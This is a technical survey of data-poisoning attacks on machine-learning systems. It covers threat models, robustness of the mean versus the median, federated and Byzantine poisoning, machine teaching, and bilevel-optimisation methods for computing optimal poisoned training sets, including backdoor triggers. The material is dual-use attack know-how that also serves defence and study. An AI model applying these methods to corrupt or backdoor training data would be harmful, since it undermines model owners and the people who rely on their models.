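# Training-set poisoning: optimal attacks, machine teaching and the limits in multi-party learning

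## Poisoned training data: who can add what, and to what end

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An adversary chooses or alters some of the examples, and the system's owner trains on the whole set as usual. Depending on the adversary's goal, the resulting model may make more mistakes overall or get one particular input wrong. The adversary needs access to some of the training data but not to the finished model.

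The first known attack of this kind dates from 2006, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency, NIST (2025). It targeted a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. The next targets were spam filters. As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, the filter trains on those messages as spam, and it then gives legitimate mail a high spam score.

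Fewer poisoning attacks are documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists users' corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and the submission of near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. All of these systems kept learning from new input after release. NIST nonetheless considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. Goldblum and colleagues stress how freely dataset builders give outsiders that control. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, send samples directly to whoever is collecting them, or join a network of devices that train one model together.

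### The learner, and what one bad point does to it

For the theory, a learner is a map: a training set goes in, a model comes out. Call the training set S = {z₁, …, zₙ}. In supervised learning each zᵢ is an input with its label, say a photograph and the word "cat". The model is a vector of parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly those parameters fit the example z. The standard learner works by empirical risk minimisation, which means that it picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the training set:

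θ̂(S) = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + ρ‖θ‖²

The last term is an optional penalty on large parameters, whose weight, ρ, the owner sets. Nothing in the formula depends on where an example came from.

The simplest learner of this sort is the mean. As *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) points out, the mean of a list of numbers xᵢ is the θ that minimises the sum of squared distances (θ − xᵢ)². The mean is therefore a trained model, and we can work out by hand how to poison it.

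The numbers from 1 to 100 have a sum of 5,050 and a mean of 50.5. An adversary who wants to raise the mean to 1,000 by adding one number x solves (5,050 + x)/101 = 1,000 and adds x = 95,950. One added number can set the mean to any value in this way. The median, which minimises the sum of absolute distances, starts halfway between 50 and 51. Adding 95,950 moves it only to 51, the 51st smallest of the 101 numbers, and adding a billion would have the same effect.

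The mean and the median differ in how much a single example can move them. Each minimizes a total loss, and at the minimum the derivatives of the individual losses sum to zero. For the mean, the loss is squared distance, whose derivative grows with distance, so one point far enough away can outweigh the other hundred. The median minimizes absolute distance, whose derivative is +1 or −1 at any distance, so a bad point can offset only one good point. To move the median outside the honest range, the adversary therefore needs as many points as there are honest ones. With 100 honest points, 99 huge additions leave the median at 100, the largest honest value, and one more allows it to go higher. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) draws the same contrast for samples from a bell curve.

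The number 95,950 is easy to spot in that list. If the owner throws out everything outside the range from 1 to 100, one added point can shift the mean by less than half a unit. To shift it further, the adversary has to add more points.

### Measuring the amount of poison

Papers measure the amount in two ways, and mixing them up is easy. The poisoning ratio ε_d is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. The poisoning share λ is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of all points. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use both, with the conversion

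λ = ε_d / (1 + ε_d), and in the other direction ε_d = λ / (1 − λ).

Adding three poisoned points to 100 clean ones gives a poisoned-to-clean ratio of ε_d = 3% and a poisoned share of the whole set of λ = 3/103, or about 2.9%. The two measures are nearly equal at such small doses but differ greatly at large ones. A ratio of 100% is a share of 50%, and a ratio of 900% is a share of 90%. Ratios above 100% occur in the literature, and Lu and colleagues observe that some attacks on neural networks lower accuracy noticeably only at such doses. At ε_d = 3%, an attack from 2022 lowered a small network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a larger network's by 5.54 points on the photographs of CIFAR-10.

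The poisoned share λ is easier to calculate with, because it describes the mix of data the learner sees. If the clean data follow a distribution μ and the poisoned data a distribution ν, the training set follows the mixture (1 − λ)μ + λν. To move the mean from a to b, the poisoned points must average a + (b − a)/λ, so an adversary with half the share has to place its points twice as far from a, on average.

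### Four ways in which adversaries differ

A claim about what poisoning can achieve means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary can do, knows and wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by goal, knowledge and capability. It helps to split capability into control over the examples and control over their labels, since an adversary often has one without the other.

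An adversary who posts material for a crawler can only add to a clean set, while one who breaks into a database might delete or alter records. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines all three cases for a clean sample of n points and a budget of λ. An adversary who adds points contributes nλ/(1 − λ) of them, so that they make up a share λ of the result. One who deletes points removes λn of them, and one who alters points changes λn of them at will.

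Altering is the strongest of these. For example, the median of the numbers from 1 to 100 is 50.5. Adding three huge numbers moves it to 52, and so does deleting the three smallest. Replacing the three smallest with huge ones moves it to 53.5, twice the shift. The adversary gains from choosing which honest points to discard. As *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) explains, an altering adversary makes this choice after inspecting the sample, whereas under pure addition the poison displaces a random selection of honest points.

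The crudest attack for an adversary who controls the labels is label flipping, which changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. Adding a few similar examples with the wrong label is often enough to get one particular input misclassified. Many real adversaries can't choose the labels. For example, anyone can upload a program to a malware-analysis platform, but antivirus engines decide whether it counts as malicious. Adversaries under this restriction can use clean-label attacks, in which every example is correctly labeled and the harm comes from the choice of inputs, or from changes to them too slight for a person to notice. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

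A fully informed ("white-box") adversary knows the clean training data, the type of model, and the training algorithm with its settings. A less informed adversary can gather similar data, train a stand-in model, compute poisoned data against it, and hope that the same data works against the real target. Cinà and colleagues say that most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge work this way.

Theorists usually assume that an attacker knows everything, though few real attackers do. They assume this because a fully informed attacker can do anything a partly informed one can, so a limit on the damage from a fully informed attacker applies to both. The limit also still holds if the training data leak. The success of attacks using stand-in models suggests that secrecy was never much of a defence.

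However, a successful white-box attack proves that a harmful dataset exists but does not show whether an outsider could find it. The preference is reversed for theorems stating that an attack always succeeds, which are stronger the less the adversary needs to know.

**The goal.** Five goals recur in the literature:

- An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate over all inputs. NIST counts this as an attack on availability, since a classifier that is wrong often enough is as good as switched off.
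- A subpopulation attack raises the error on one group of inputs, which the adversary defines by shared features or by similarity. The number of poisoned points it needs grows with the size of the group.
- An instance-targeted attack aims at one known input, or a handful. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes the output when one particular person says one particular digit.
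- A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. The adversary must then also place the trigger in the inputs it wants misclassified.
- A model-targeted attack starts from the parameters that the adversary wants and looks for data that induce them.

The last of these can stand in for the others. Lu and colleagues suggest listing the parameter vectors that would cause the desired harm, then checking whether poisoned data can produce any of them.

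The owner's chance of noticing depends heavily on the goal. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 MNIST digits and on 8,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In one set of runs they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. At 20% wrong labels, logistic regression on the digits fell from 90.1% accuracy to 83.0%, while a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point. (They altered examples instead of adding them, so 20% is a share, and the corresponding ratio is 1,600 to 6,400, or 25%.)

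In the other runs they stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square on some images and relabelled those images as class 0. In every run, even at a dose of 5%, the trained models classified between 96.7% and 100% of stamped test images as class 0. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 points, and by at most 1.2 on the digits. An owner who looks only at test accuracy has a fair chance of catching the flipped labels in the linear models but almost no chance of catching the backdoor. The models were small and the flips were random, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what a careful adversary could do.

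A careful adversary would compute its poisoned examples. This is difficult because the adversary controls the data but cares about the model, so it has to predict the outcome of training. In 2015, Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu formulated this as one optimisation problem inside another.

### Several parties, one model

In federated learning, several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, describe how eight German university hospitals trained joint models on 8,104 cardiac CT images to help plan heart-valve replacements. Privacy law makes it hard to pool such scans, so each hospital received the current model, trained it on its own scans and sent the new weights to a central server. The server averaged the weights and started the next round.

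*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) defines the general terms. Each of m parties contributes data or messages, and the aggregator, a fixed algorithm, turns the contributions into one model. For the hospitals, m = 8 and the server is the aggregator. The adversary controls k of the parties, which are called corrupted. One corrupted hospital is an eighth of the parties, whatever share of the scans it holds. The parties' data may also differ, as in the German project, where some hospitals had labelled anatomical structures that others had not.

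Although nobody attacked that project, it shows how little an aggregator may be able to see. The researchers could not inspect the labels at other sites, but they could compare the relative positions of anatomical landmarks across hospitals, which detects outliers without disclosing anything about a patient. Some systems also mask each party's update cryptographically, which, as Goldblum and colleagues note, makes it impossible to screen updates for corruption.

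A corrupted hospital can cheat in two ways. In data poisoning, it alters its scans or labels and then runs the training program correctly, so the update it sends is the true result of training on a bad dataset. Or it can skip the training and send whatever numbers it likes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, call this Byzantine failure, and others call it model poisoning. If the server takes a plain average, a hospital that knows or guesses the other seven updates can put the average wherever it wants, as in the earlier example of the mean. Data poisoning is a special case of sending false updates, since a hospital can always compute the update that a poisoned dataset would produce and send that.

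Against a well-designed aggregator, data poisoning can cause worst-case error of the same order as arbitrary false updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied a broad class of smooth losses with fewer than half the parties corrupted. They proved that under data poisoning alone, the worst-case error of any method in the usual gradient-based family is at least of order (k/m)·ζ², where ζ² measures how much the honest parties' gradients differ from one another. They also proved that a robust method achieves error of the same order against arbitrary false updates. The method replaces the server's average with a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values in each coordinate before averaging. Two years earlier, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had shown that in federated systems that fit a personal model to each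 party, every attack by false gradients has a counterpart that uses only poisoned data. That result assumes that the system learns accurately with high probability when given enough honest data.

Plain averaging offers no such protection. *Secure yet fragile* reports tests on medical images in which backdoors planted by compromised participants worked on up to 99.93% of triggered images in one dataset and 100% in another.

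An adversary might also control a little of every party's data instead of all the data of a few. In the 2024 analysis, if a fraction β of each party's examples is bad, the resulting error is of order β·σ², where σ² is the spread of gradients within a single party, and differences between parties do not affect it. Hospitals often differ a lot, so full control of one hospital in ten will tend to do more damage than control of a tenth of the scans in each. Mahloujifar and colleagues combine the two kinds of limit in (k,p)-poisoning, where the adversary controls k parties and can push each one's data only a distance p from the honest distribution.

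## Machine teaching: the smallest training set that produces a chosen model

The outcome of training is easiest to predict when the adversary writes the entire training set, because no honest examples affect the result. The adversary starts from a target model, θ*, and looks for data that lead the learner to it. This reverses ordinary learning, which starts from data and looks for a model. Researchers study the problem as machine teaching, often for benign purposes such as choosing which rocks to show a geology student.

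Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the general form. The teacher looks for the training set D that solves

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + γ · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D).

Here A is the learner and θ̂ is the model it returns. The teaching risk measures how far that model is from what the teacher wants, for instance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The teaching cost is often just the number of examples, and the weight γ sets how much one more example must reduce the risk to be worth adding. A teacher can also fix one of the two and minimise the other, finding either the lowest-cost training set that brings the learner within some tolerance of the target or the lowest-risk training set for a given cost. If the teacher is an attacker, the risk measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, and the cost measures the attacker's effort.

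### Two examples can be enough

Suppose a learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. With n randomly drawn examples, the typical gap between neighbours is about 1/n, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses which numbers to have labelled can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, even if the permitted error shrinks to a billionth.

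Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this count into a general measure. Take a class C of possible rules, which they call concepts. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension of C is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over c in C of the smallest |T|, where T is a teaching set for c.

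This definition also rules out cheating. A teacher and a learner could otherwise agree in advance that the seventh example stands for the seventh concept, and a single example would always be enough. Goldman and Kearns require the teaching set to work for every learner that returns a concept consistent with the data, including learners that have no such agreement with the teacher.

The VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the concepts in C can label in every possible way, is the usual measure for learning from random examples, but it's a poor guide to teaching. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one concept labels every input positive and each of the others labels all but one input positive. The VC dimension is 1, but to teach the concept without exceptions, the teacher has to show every input, since any input left out might be the exception. Without that concept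 in the class, one example is enough to teach any of the rest. In another of their classes, of n concepts, the teaching dimension is 1 and the VC dimension is log₂ n. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension is exponential for a natural class, small logical formulae built without negation.

Goldman and Kearns's learner only rules out concepts that contradict the examples. On the real line, it can never single out one threshold, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two examples. Most learners used in practice also have a rule for choosing among the models that fit, and a teacher who knows the rule can exploit it.

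Consider the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Formally, it returns the shortest weight vector v, with an offset b, such that y(v·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example x with label y = ±1. To teach it the weights w with an offset of zero, it is enough to supply two points:

x₊ = w/‖w‖² labelled +1, and x₋ = −w/‖w‖² labelled −1.

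The proof starts with the constraints that the two points impose, v·w/‖w‖² + b ≥ 1 and v·w/‖w‖² − b ≥ 1. Adding them gives v·w ≥ ‖w‖². The shortest vector that satisfies this is w itself, since any other vector with at least as large a component in w's direction is longer. With v = w, the constraints become b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, so b = 0. For w = (3, 4), the squared length is 25 and the points are (0.12, 0.16) and (−0.12, −0.16). The same two-point construction works in a million dimensions, where the VC dimension of flat boundaries is a million and one.

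### How the loss function sets the count

Most learners don't insist on fitting every example. They minimise total loss plus the penalty ρ‖w‖², as in the formula for empirical risk minimisation. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out the smallest teaching sets for three such learners. Ridge regression predicts a number and uses squared error. The soft-margin support vector machine and logistic regression are classifiers whose losses level off for examples well on the correct side. Liu and Zhu's results look like this when the penalty is written as ρ‖w‖²:

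| Learner | Exact weights, no offset | Exact weights and offset | Decision boundary only (no offset / offset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | not applicable |
| Support vector machine | ⌈2ρ‖w‖²⌉ | 2⌈ρ‖w‖²⌉, or one fewer | 1 / 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈2ρ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈ρ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉, or one fewer | 1 / 2 |

(The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and w is not zero.)

At the minimum, the gradients of the examples' losses must cancel the gradient of the penalty. The penalty's gradient has an inner product of 2ρ‖w‖² with w, and the examples must together offset this amount. In a support vector machine, an example with score t = y(w·x) under the target model offsets at most t, and nothing once t exceeds 1, so no example can offset more than 1. In logistic regression, it offsets t/(1 + eᵗ), which never exceeds 0.2785. Dividing 2ρ‖w‖² by these caps gives the table's entries. Squared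 error has no cap, because the teacher can choose an arbitrarily large label, so one example can balance any penalty.

For w = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5, the penalty's pull is 25. The minimum for a support vector machine with an offset is then 25 or 26 examples, and 13 copies of each of the two points above are enough. Logistic regression needs 90. But an attacker who only cares how inputs are classified can aim for a shorter vector in the same direction. The boundary stays the same, the penalty's pull is weaker, and two examples are enough again.

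These sets work only if the teacher knows how the learner works. Suppose the teacher wants a ridge regression with penalty weight ρ = 1 to learn the line through zero with slope 1. A single example at x = 1 needs the label 2, because with the label 1 the penalty would shrink the slope to 1/2. If the learner's ρ is 2 instead, the same example produces a slope of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who doesn't know ρ can't teach the exact target with any finite set, but may be able to estimate ρ by querying the learner for predictions. The same weakness appears with human learners. *Machine Teaching and its Applications* (Zhu, 2018) reports an experiment on natural-science categories in which people scored 69.3% after training on examples optimised for a model of human learning, and 71.2% after training on examples chosen only to cover the range.

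### Choosing from a pool

Many adversaries have to pick their examples from real emails or photographs instead of inventing them. With m candidates there are 2ᵐ possible training sets, and finding the best one is generally hard. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to set cover, a standard problem with no known fast exact method, because each example rules out some of the wrong concepts and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Servedio proved that the search is NP-hard even for concepts as simple as the overlap of two half-spaces.

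Recent work keeps this structure but changes how the teaching set is measured or what counts as success. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies set cover to a learner that must infer a reward function, and counts first the environments the teacher uses and then the items of feedback. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops the assumption that the learner reasons flawlessly. The teacher looks for a set that makes an approximately correct result likely, and the paper gives tight bounds on the running time of that search.

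An attacker who can only select examples from a restricted pool can still do harm. Zhu's slides describe a "camouflage attack" that secretly trains a classifier for one task with genuine examples of another. In one case, a model trained on handwritten fives and twos separates photographs of guns from photographs of phones. The attacker searches the pool for the training subset that gives the model the lowest loss on the secret task while still looking statistically like the whole pool to an inspector.

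An attacker can replace some of these searches with a simpler greedy one. A function f on sets is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers it. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) considers attacks in which each item i has a cost cᵢ and the attacker has a budget L. A greedy attacker keeps adding the item with the largest gain in f per unit of cost. Mei and Zhu state that if f is monotone and submodular and the costs add up, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible value.

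The greedy rule as described needs one more step for this to hold. Suppose the budget is 100, one item has a gain of 2 and uses 1 unit of the budget, and another has a gain of 100 and uses all 100 units. The greedy attacker picks the first item, which leaves too little budget for the second, and ends up with 2% of the optimum. The standard remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single item that fits the budget and keep the better of the two. This step matters little when every item uses only a small share of the budget.

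Mei and Zhu give two cases that fit the conditions. The first is an attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The attacker adds positive examples from a pool, and each one changes the classifier's predictions in some region from negative to positive. The damage is the probability that a future input falls in any of these regions. Returns diminish because the regions overlap, and the guarantee applies to the actual damage.

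The guarantee means less in the other case, label flipping. Mei and Zhu score each flip by how much it lowers the target model's loss on the training data. These scores add up, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem, choosing the flips with the highest total score that fit within a budget. As Mei and Zhu acknowledge, this leaves out the learner's own optimisation, so training may not produce the target model even if that model's loss is low. They tried the attack on 699 breast-tumour records, aiming to reverse the sign of one feature's weight and leave the others unchanged. Each flip had a random cost between 1 and 10, and the budget was 700, enough for about 127 flips chosen at random. Choosing flips greedily raised the score rapidly, while random flips lowered it. Because the budget was so generous, the experiment mostly shows that it matters which labels are flipped.

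### Teaching one example at a time

Many learners take examples in sequence and adjust their weights after each one, so a teacher must also choose the order. Suppose the learner moves its weights from wₜ to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the current example and α is the step size. Its squared distance from the target w* is then

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² + α²‖g‖² − 2α(wₜ − w*)·g.

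Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, call ‖g‖² the difficulty of an example and (wₜ − w*)·g its usefulness. At each step, their teacher chooses the example that brings the learner closest to the target, which favours easy examples early on and harder ones later. They prove that the learner gets within ε of the target after O(log(1/ε)) examples. The theorem assumes that the teacher knows everything about the learner and can construct any input up to a fixed length, that the learner's step size is fixed, and that the loss is suitable, such as a smooth, strongly convex one.

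Choosing each example to bring the learner as close as possible to the target does not always get it there in the fewest steps. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) treats teaching as a control problem, in which the teacher uses examples to steer the learner's weights to the target in as few steps as possible. The learner fits a linear model by gradient descent on squared error, with inputs of length at most 1 and labels between −1 and 1. The limit on labels makes the task harder than in the regression version of Liu and colleagues' theorem, where labels can be any size.

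In the most extreme comparison reported, with endpoints (0, 8) and (16, 0) and a step size of 0.01, the optimal sequence took 346 examples, a teacher that always steered in a straight line took 2,849, and the greedy teacher took 10,581. The greedy teacher makes quick progress at first but reaches a position from which it can only push the weights directly outward, and each example barely moves them. The optimal route looks like a detour but avoids such positions.

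Lessard and colleagues also prove that at least one optimal route always lies in a single plane, however many weights the model has, which makes the problem manageable for this learner. Other learners are harder to attack optimally. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) notes that their update rules are usually highly nonlinear and that the control view doesn't by itself supply an efficient solution. Small numerical errors also accumulate when a sequence computed in advance is used, moving the learner away from the planned route, so a real attacker would want to observe the learner and correct the sequence during training.

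### Repairing a training set

The owner of a training set can use the same mathematics to look for wrong labels. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) starts with a training set that has some wrong labels and a few trusted items that an expert has verified. There are too few trusted items to train on, so the method looks for the fewest label changes that make the retrained model classify the trusted items correctly. A human then checks the examples whose labels were changed.

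Searching over all combinations of labels is infeasible for large sets, so the method makes the problem continuous. It lets each example carry a mixture of labels, say 80% "hire" and 20% "reject", and measures how much weight has moved away from the original labels. It also replaces the requirement that the model predict every trusted item correctly with the average loss on those items. Finally, it replaces the training step with an equation that holds at the learner's optimum, so it can use gradients to improve the labels.

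In Zhu's slides, the attacker makes the smallest change to the data that gets a chosen input misclassified, and the defender then makes the smallest change that gets it classified correctly again. Zhu asks when the second change restores the original data and leaves the question open. It may not, because different sets of labels can have the same effect on one input. The defender also needs a trusted item similar to the inputs the attack affects. Otherwise the model already classifies the trusted items correctly, and the method changes nothing.

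### When honest data are already there

An attacker who can only add to an existing set D₀ solves the same problem with the constraint θ̂ = A(D₀ ∪ D), where D contains only the poisoned points. The examples in D₀ also influence the weights, so the attacker has to counteract them as well as the penalty.

Suppose that D₀ for a support vector machine contains 100 honest points and that the target w misclassifies all of them with a score of −1. Each honest point pulls against the target with a strength of 1, while a poisoned point can pull towards it with a strength of at most 1. For w = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5, the attacker needs at least 125 poisoned points instead of 25, and with 1,000 such honest points it needs at least 1,025. Because the number of poisoned points needed grows with the honest data, unlike the fixed teaching dimension, the useful measure becomes the poisoned share. Ridge regression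 remains an exception if the inputs and labels are unbounded, since a single example can still cancel any finite pull, just as the number 95,950 did for the mean.

The recipes for the poisoned points no longer apply either, because the right points now depend on every honest example. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya explain in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) that, for some learners with convex losses, the attacker can replace the training step with the conditions that hold at its optimum. Mei and Zhu computed their attacks this way in 2015.

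## Optimal poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

When most of a training set is clean, an attacker has to predict how the learner will respond to each possible change in the data. Mei and Zhu's general method for doing this followed a narrower attack from 2012, which adds a single example to the training set of a support vector machine.

### One added point

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, fix the label of the added example and let the attacker choose its input, x_c. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and also holds a separate validation set. The aim is to find the x_c that maximises the retrained classifier's total hinge loss on that validation set. (The hinge loss is the support vector machine's own loss. It is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily for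 the others.)

The attacker needs to know how the trained classifier changes as x_c moves. The weights of a trained linear support vector machine are a weighted sum of the training examples,

w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each aᵢ between 0 and C,

where the owner sets the constant C, which corresponds to 1/(2ρ) for a penalty weight of ρ. Examples well on the correct side have aᵢ = 0 and no influence. Examples inside the margin or on the wrong side have aᵢ = C. The remaining examples lie exactly on the margin, and their multipliers take whatever values keep them there. If x_c moves a tiny distance, no example changes group, and those on the margin have to stay on it. This gives a system of linear equations for how the multipliers and the offset respond, and from these the attacker gets the derivative of the validation loss. The attacker moves x_c a small fixed distance uphill, retrains, and repeats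 until the loss stops rising.

The search starts from an honest example with its label flipped. It can stop early if the starting point is badly chosen, because x_c may move to where its multiplier is zero and its position no longer matters. With a linear classifier, a point's contribution to w grows with its length, so the loss has no maximum, and Biggio and colleagues had to confine x_c to a box. In their two-dimensional test, the search ended in a corner of the box.

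They then tried the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, adding one poisoned image, about 1% of the training set, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The flipped label alone did much less damage, as the error at the start of each search shows. The finished images look like blends of the two digits. For instance, the foot of the 7 straightens to resemble a 1.

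*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which covers the same experiment, reports that each of these results was the best of five restarts. Without restarts, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error. The training sets also had fewer images than each image has pixels, which probably gave a single point unusual leverage.

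### Attacker risk and attacker effort

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put attacks of this kind into one general form. The attacker starts from the original data D₀ and looks for the data set D that solves

minimise R_A(θ̂) + E_A(D, D₀) over the allowed sets D, subject to θ̂ ∈ argmin over θ of O_L(D, θ).

This is the machine-teaching objective for an attacker who starts from existing data. R_A is still the attacker's risk, but the effort E_A now measures how large or conspicuous the changes to D₀ are. O_L is the learner's training objective.

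The choice of R_A, E_A and the allowed sets defines a particular attack. For example, R_A can be infinite unless the model meets some condition, and the allowed sets might be all those that differ from D₀ in at most 50 items. Biggio and colleagues' attack also fits this form. Each allowed set is D₀ plus one extra point, the risk is the negative of the validation loss, and the effort is zero.

This formulation limits the poisoned share λ only if the attacker's allowed sets do. In Mei and Zhu's attacks on classifiers, the attacker may change the features of every training example, but not the labels, and the attacker's objective penalises the total size of the changes. In their survey of poisoning, Cinà and colleagues consider control over such a high fraction of the data a very demanding assumption, since training data often come from many sources.

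### Why such problems are hard

Because the constraint is itself an optimisation problem, the whole is a bilevel problem, in which the attacker chooses data at the upper level and the model is trained on it at the lower level. Such problems are hard even if both levels are linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the upper level can reach a given value, even when its only variable is a number between 0 and 1. In the proof, the lower level extracts the base-3 digits of that number. One number can thus encode a true-or-false value for each of n variables, and finding the best number amounts to finding out whether a logical formula has a solution. The theorem is about linear bilevel problems in general, not training in particular, but it shows that having few upper-level variables isn't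 enough to make a bilevel problem easy.

*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that with polynomials at both levels, the problem is at least as hard as anything in the complexity class one level above NP, and concludes that a workable method has to assume some regularity at the lower level. Numerical error can also be a danger. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) shows that if the lower level is nonconvex, an arbitrarily small violation of its constraints can put the computed solution arbitrarily far from the true one.

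Mei and Zhu therefore restrict both levels. The learner's objective must be convex and regular, and the attacker can make only continuous changes, such as changes to numerical features or regression targets. They leave attacks that flip class labels to future work.

### From two levels to one gradient

For a smooth convex objective without constraints, a model is optimal exactly when the gradient of the objective is zero. The attacker can therefore replace "θ is the result of training on D" with the equation

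F(D, θ) = ∇_θ O_L(D, θ) = 0.

If the learner has constraints of its own, the attacker uses the full KKT conditions. These add a multiplier for each constraint to the gradient equation. They also require the constraints to hold, the multipliers of inequalities to be non-negative, and each of those multipliers to be zero unless its inequality is tight. The result is a single-level problem over D, θ and the multipliers.

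This replacement is exact for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves that the training objective is strongly convex, so exactly one θ satisfies the equation. With a nonconvex learner, saddle points and poor local optima that training might never reach would also satisfy the equation.

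The attacker still needs the derivative of θ with respect to D and usually has no formula for θ. The implicit function theorem gets around this. Suppose that the data change by a small amount dD and the retrained model changes by dθ. The gradient has to be zero both before and after, so its total change is zero:

H dθ + B dD = 0, where H = ∂²O_L/∂θ² and B = ∂²O_L/∂θ∂D.

H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training objective. B is the cross-derivative, which measures how a change in the data shifts the gradient. Solving for dθ gives

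∂θ/∂D = −H⁻¹B.

The theorem guarantees that this derivative exists if F is continuously differentiable and H is invertible. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's whole objective with respect to the data, or hypergradient, is then

∇_D E_A − BᵀH⁻¹∇_θR_A.

The attacker can avoid inverting H by solving one linear system, Hv = ∇_θR_A, and multiplying the solution v by Bᵀ. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023) use this method in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, solving both the training problem and the linear system only approximately.

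The attacker then takes a step of size α downhill and projects the result back onto the allowed sets:

D ← Proj(D − α · hypergradient).

Mei and Zhu's paper prints a plus sign here, which must be a misprint, since a step along the gradient would increase the objective they minimise. After each step, the attacker retrains on the new D to get the exact θ, because the derivative predicts θ accurately only for small changes in D. The attacker repeats this cycle until the objective stops falling.

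A training set with a single example is enough to check the formula. Ridge regression with no offset and a penalty weight of 1, trained on one example at x with the label 1, minimises (1 − wx)² + w², which gives w = x/(x² + 1). At x = 2 the learned weight is 0.4, the Hessian is 2x² + 2 = 10, and the cross-derivative is 4wx − 2 = 1.2. The derivative of the learned weight with respect to x is therefore −1.2/10 = −0.12. If the attacker moves x to 2.1, the formula predicts a weight of 0.388, and retraining gives 0.3882.

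The same example shows how the method can fail. Suppose the attacker wants w = −0.5 and ignores effort, so the best choice is x = −1. Starting from x = 2, every downhill step increases x because that lowers the weight. The weight then approaches zero but never becomes negative. Starting from x = 0.5, the search moves left through zero and reaches x = −1. The result depends on the starting point because the attacker's problem is not convex in x, even though the learner's problem is convex in w.

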